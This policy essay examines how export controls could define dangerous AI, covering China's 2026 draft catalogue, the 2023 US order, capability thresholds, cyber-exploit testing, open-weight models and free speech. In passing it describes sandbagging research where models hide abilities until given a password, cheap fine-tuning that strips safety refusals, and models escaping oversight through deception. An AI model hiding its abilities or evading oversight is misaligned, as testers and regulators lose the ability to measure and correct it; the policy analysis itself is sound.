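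The catalogue has two classes. Chinese companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while a longer list of technologies is restricted, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies.

The ministries sorted some of the AI entries by data and use. The prohibited items include large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and high-performance agents made specially or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Rong's article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, *No Getting Away Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026). Models trained on "important data" are only restricted. Both terms are grades in China's Data Security Law of 2021, which reserves "core" for data that bear on national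 security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. Zhao Qiuyan, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), praised the two grades as a way of fitting regulation to end use.

A developer knows what data it will use, so it can apply a definition based on training data before training starts. An inspector would find this harder, because nobody can reliably determine a model's training data from its weights. The definition also does not measure danger, so a weak model trained on secret state records is prohibited because it might reveal them, but a model that learned to write malware from public web pages may not be covered by any entry based on training data.

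### Numbers for models and agents

Other entries in the draft use numbers. By Rong's account, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions. It took at least 10^26 operations to train, the figure BIS had used in 2025, or it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. For agents, any one of these is enough:

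- planning: the agent splits a task into a chain of 20 or more steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in the split and 90 per cent success on the steps;
- coordination: at least 60 agents work at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent, and reach 85 per cent consistency;
- tools: the agent can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 per cent of the time, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more.

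These thresholds are much harder to check than the length of an encryption key, because the result depends on which tasks the tester picks. An agent may complete 95 per cent of the steps in booking a trip and 70 per cent of the steps in closing a company's accounts. The planning figure is also lower than it sounds. If an agent succeeds on each step 90 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step chain without an error only 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20).

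A separate entry covers agents that decide within 200 milliseconds, control at least ten units and beat 90 per cent of people on a standard game benchmark. The military concern is probably that such agents could control many drones or vehicles at once. Rong thinks the entry may also cover the engines behind game-playing systems such as Tencent's Juewu.

The ranking condition has a different weakness. A developer whose model ranks tenth in the world leaves the restricted class if a rival releases a better one, even though its own model's capabilities haven't changed. BIS accepted the same effect in 2025 when it tied its limit on model weights to the best published model.

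### What China would count as an export

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in a question-and-answer statement that the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers is an export. Letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface is not an export, and neither is offering a light version that runs on the user's own device. A company that puts a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad can get an automatic licence.

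American lawyers had made the same distinction when they criticised the June order. Tech Policy Press wrote that a hosted model gives users abroad "access to capability rather than possession of technology". China's ministries based their draft on that distinction, which Lutnick had ignored. However, the ministry's statement applies the exclusion to restricted models and does not extend it to prohibited ones.

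The draft does not cover technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper. The ministry promised automatic licences for future open releases, with approval more or less on filing. Rong puts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 above two trillion parameters, but the published versions of Kimi and Qwen are exempt, so only ERNIE, which Baidu has kept closed, faces a real restriction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would be covered because of its rank, but DeepSeek has already published the weights.

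The ministry gave misuse as one reason for the draft, which would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. But a foreign hacker could still query a restricted Chinese model over the internet, or download a published one, without anyone applying for a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about going further and limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

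The draft does much more to keep the technology in Chinese ownership. Rong traces this partly to Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, which moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and the Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026.

The interim rules fit this reading. Since 16 October, Announcement No. 48 (2026) of the commerce and science ministries has required companies to register certain deals, and it will do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register deals they had begun but not finished. When registering, they must name the recipient, destination, use and expected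 price.

The Internet Association had suggested something similar to BIS in 2019, with reporting in place of licences while officials learned about a field. The Chinese ministries will be able to see which deals meet their proposed numbers before they make those numbers final. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December.

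### The American definition of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 contained the US government's most careful attempt to describe AI by dangerous tasks. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on a broad range of data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data that people have not labelled), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do:

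- make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- escape human control or oversight through deception.

Under the 2023 wording, a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the abilities it covered. That would have settled one argument of June 2026, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards, so either both would qualify or neither would.

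The order's phrase about easy modification causes most of the difficulty. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen et al., 2023) describes removing most of the refusals from a published Meta model for less than $200. Once a model's weights are public, an ability it has but refuses to use is therefore nearly always easy to recover. Teaching a model a new ability costs far more, and the order did not define how much effort counted as easy.

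The parameter condition works less well now that developers can distil much of a large model's ability into a small one, which might fall below the threshold of tens of billions of parameters. The broad-data condition excluded specialised models, including those trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences, even though such a model might help most with a biological weapon.

Officials never had to apply the definition on its own. The order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, and until then it required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers above those limits had to tell the government about their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. BIS drafted a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked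 the order in January 2025. The only task-based definition of AI that the US government has written was therefore applied by counting training operations, and it required only a report, which costs a company much less than a licence.

Rozenshtein's alternative, treating a model's answers as the export, would also fit the export rules badly. According to an article in Just Security, the rules assume separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, but a model produces new information on demand for users who may be anonymous.

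### Thresholds in company policies and in law

AI developers have written the most detailed capability definitions, in policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can use tools to produce, without human intervention, working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies.

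Lawmakers have mostly required companies to have capability thresholds without setting the levels themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It is meant to prevent single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must publish how they define and assess their own thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, also leaves the levels to the developers who sign it, but calls for measurable levels and, in most cases, outside evaluators.

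The developer usually sets the threshold, picks the tests and runs them. This is tolerable when the result only triggers the company's own safeguards, but it would be odd in export control, where a low score would let the company sell without a licence. The available outside testers are small government bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

Even developers have found it hard to tell when a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon, though it had not established that the model would. OpenAI took the same precaution over cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A company can restrict its own product because of such doubts. If a government did the same, it would require licences for models that nobody had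 shown to be dangerous, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

In biology, the gap between what a test measures and the actual danger is especially wide. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often outdid human experts in biology. Those results show knowledge, but to find out whether a model helps novices make something dangerous, researchers have to compare how well novices with the model and novices with only the internet can make a harmless substitute. Such a study can take months, and a newer model may be released before it ends.

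Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controls meant to prevent biological weapons may be raising the risk. The rules could get in the way of testing, because a tester who gets a controlled production method from a model may need a licence before showing it to a foreign colleague.

### How much a score moves

The same model weights can produce very different test scores depending on how the model is used. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level, Google DeepMind researchers reported a score of 29 per cent in early 2024. By the end of that year, Turtayev and colleagues reached 95 per cent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* by letting a model plan, use ordinary tools and make several attempts. They also used newer models, so better technique explains only part of the increase.

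In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues compared improvements made after training, such as better prompts and access to tools, with the gain from training a larger model. Most of the improvements raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. A developer might therefore honestly measure a model as below the threshold in January and find it far above in June, because outsiders have found better ways to use it.

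What a model can do also depends on how many tokens the operator lets it use. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set models to break into simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and they saw no sign of it levelling off. The improvement required no special skill from the operator.

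Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model breaks into a given program on 2 per cent of its attempts. It has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about an 87 per cent chance in 100. If the price of running the model falls to a tenth, an attacker with the same budget can make 100 attempts instead of ten, even though the model hasn't changed. Failed tests don't rule out the capability either. If the model fails 100 times out of 100, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. At a 3 per cent success rate, someone else making 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

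A control based on a test would have to specify the tools, budget and number of attempts allowed. Exporters would then know whether the control applied to them, but an attacker could spend more than the test's budget.

A licence requirement also gives the developer a reason to want a low score, which it can get by testing lazily or by training the model to do badly. Van der Weij and colleagues, in *AI Sandbagging* (2024), trained models to hide particular abilities until the user typed a password. A government tester with only the product as sold might not notice the hidden abilities.

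### One candidate: unknown flaws in well-defended software

Suppose BIS wanted to control any AI model that "finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help". This definition is close to OpenAI's Critical level and to one of the examples in the 2023 order, and the capability it describes is no longer hypothetical.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker full control of the machine, with no human involved after the first request. Anthropic also ran the model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most important flaw cost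 less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Each part of the definition needs a decision before it can go into a rule. A flaw is "unknown" only until the tester reports it, so testers cannot reuse it, and testing two models a month apart means using different software. Testers could instead use repaired flaws that were disclosed after the model's training ended, but a model with internet access might look them up.

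"Well-defended" is harder to define. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic ran the test without the browser's sandbox, one of its main defences. The result is strong evidence of a jump in capability between the two models, but weaker evidence about Firefox as people use it. "Without human help" is also unclear, because it doesn't specify whether writing the program that launches a thousand runs and sorts the results counts as help.

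A usable entry might cover a model that can, in up to 1,000 runs costing no more than $20,000 in total, produce a working exploit for a previously unreported flaw in the current version of one of ten named programs, with all the default defences on. An engineer could run that test. But the ten programs would become harder to break as their makers fixed the flaws that models found, so a later model of equal skill might fall outside the control. The price condition would have the opposite effect, because $20,000 buys more every month.

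### Defenders need the same ability

The makers of those ten programs want exactly this model. They have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and they can use a working exploit to decide which of several hundred reports to deal with first. As with intrusion software, the only difference between defensive and offensive use is whether the owner consents.

China's draft tries to distinguish technology for finding flaws, which it restricts, from technology for generating malware, which it prohibits. The distinction is sensible for specialised tools, but a general model can do both, and an exploit falls partly into each category.

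The 2021 American exception for hacking tools works better because it depends on the customer and the purpose. Providers of hosted models are well placed to apply such conditions, since they can check customers' identities, monitor their requests and cut them off. Anthropic was already limiting Mythos to chosen partners, and a rule could require the same of every provider whose model passes the test. That would burden small security firms and independent researchers the most, since they are the least likely to be included on a list of trusted customers.

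### How soon open models catch up

None of this works on a model that anyone can download, and such models are only months behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag for this kind of ability at half a year or slightly more. The lag is shorter on general benchmarks. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale.

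Both figures are averages over tests, and open models may take longer to catch up on the hardest tasks. Laboratories also keep stronger models to themselves, so open models lag further behind the best ones. But BIS took 27 months to control peptide synthesisers and about eight months to control four marine toxins, when other countries agreed unusually quickly. At either speed, if officials began writing a control when a closed model first showed the ability, open models would have it before the control was in place.

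Section 1758's three tests come out differently depending on what exactly BIS would be controlling.

| | Unpublished weights | Use of a hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development abroad | Chinese laboratories are some months behind, so a control buys about that much time | The same, and foreign customers can switch to Chinese services | Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models |
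| Effect on American development | Small for most customers, serious for foreign staff who work on the model | Large: lost foreign sales, and defenders abroad lose the tool | Large for American open developers and the companies that build on them |
| Effect on spread | Good while the developer's security holds | Fair, though customers can hide their identity or distil the model | Almost none after release |

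Only the control on unpublished weights does reasonably well, and BIS deleted its entry for weights in November 2026. Officials would still have to show that the ability is essential to national security, which should be fairly easy for this candidate. An August 2026 commentary in Just Security takes a similar view of controls in general, arguing that they may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI while open releases spread the technology across the world. A few months can be useful if software makers spend them fixing flaws.

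### After the weights are published

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that a user cannot avoid and that few suppliers control. In biology, for example, someone who gets a pathogen's design from a downloaded model still needs DNA, laboratory equipment and materials, and governments already control part of that trade.

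Restricting computing power does little against this candidate, although it is the obvious chokepoint for running a downloaded model. If an H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour, $20,000 pays for 10,000 hours, or eight chips for 52 days. BIS's November rule on remote access starts at about 760 such chips. The rule might hinder a state that wanted to attack thousands of targets at once, but a small criminal group would never come near the limit. An exploit is also just text, so customs officers have no physical item to stop.

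The remaining option is to control publication by requiring a developer to get a licence before releasing the weights of a model that passes the test. Another Just Security article warns that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. It says the controls would probably weaken American open developers without doing much about foreign risks, and it argues for judging models one at a time instead. American licensing also would not apply to the Chinese companies that publish many of the leading open models, and China's own draft would give most of them an automatic licence.

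### Free speech

In the United States, such a licence would also have to comply with the First Amendment, under which courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires government permission to publish. Lawfare describes the closest precedent. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program he had written, and the State Department used its export rules to refuse permission for both the source code and the paper describing it. A district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed about the code in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

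Bernstein's argument rested partly on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a trillion model weights, which is the best reason to think that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay and that developers have no general right to distribute them. Another Lawfare essay argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech". If so, the government would have to show that a control was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A control on models that tests show can break into software might meet that standard, but a control on every model above a certain size probably would not.

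Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but wants any licensing system for weights to carry First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court described these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. The censor must decide quickly and bears the burden of going to court and proving the case, and a judge must rule promptly.

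Export licensing has almost none of this. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, and the letter to Anthropic had no end date and came without a hearing. Firm deadlines would also suit the technology, whatever courts decide about speech. If open models are half a year behind, a licence decision that takes six months loses most of its purpose.

### Agreeing on a threshold beforehand

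Some people propose avoiding the delay by setting the threshold before any model reaches it. Holden Karnofsky argued for this in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under his proposal, developers or governments agree that certain safeguards must be in place if a model gains a certain ability, and until then nobody has to do anything. People who disagree about how soon the ability will arrive can still sign, because those who think it is far off don't expect to have to act on the promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set such thresholds.

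The quantum limits of 2024 worked much like this, but they relied on measurements that physicists already shared, and AI has no equivalent. A test that looks demanding when officials adopt it can be nearly useless a year later, as the scores on the hacking puzzles suggest. The promise can also weaken when it starts to constrain the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

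Officials could allow for this in an agreed threshold by fixing the ability and the remedy in law, letting a testing body replace the tasks every few months, and setting an expiry date for the whole arrangement. The testing body would need early access to unreleased models, which developers in the United States now give voluntarily. OpenAI had published its Critical definition a year before Anthropic reported on Mythos Preview, so the wording was ready in time. But it had no legal force, and no outside body had to test Anthropic's models against it.
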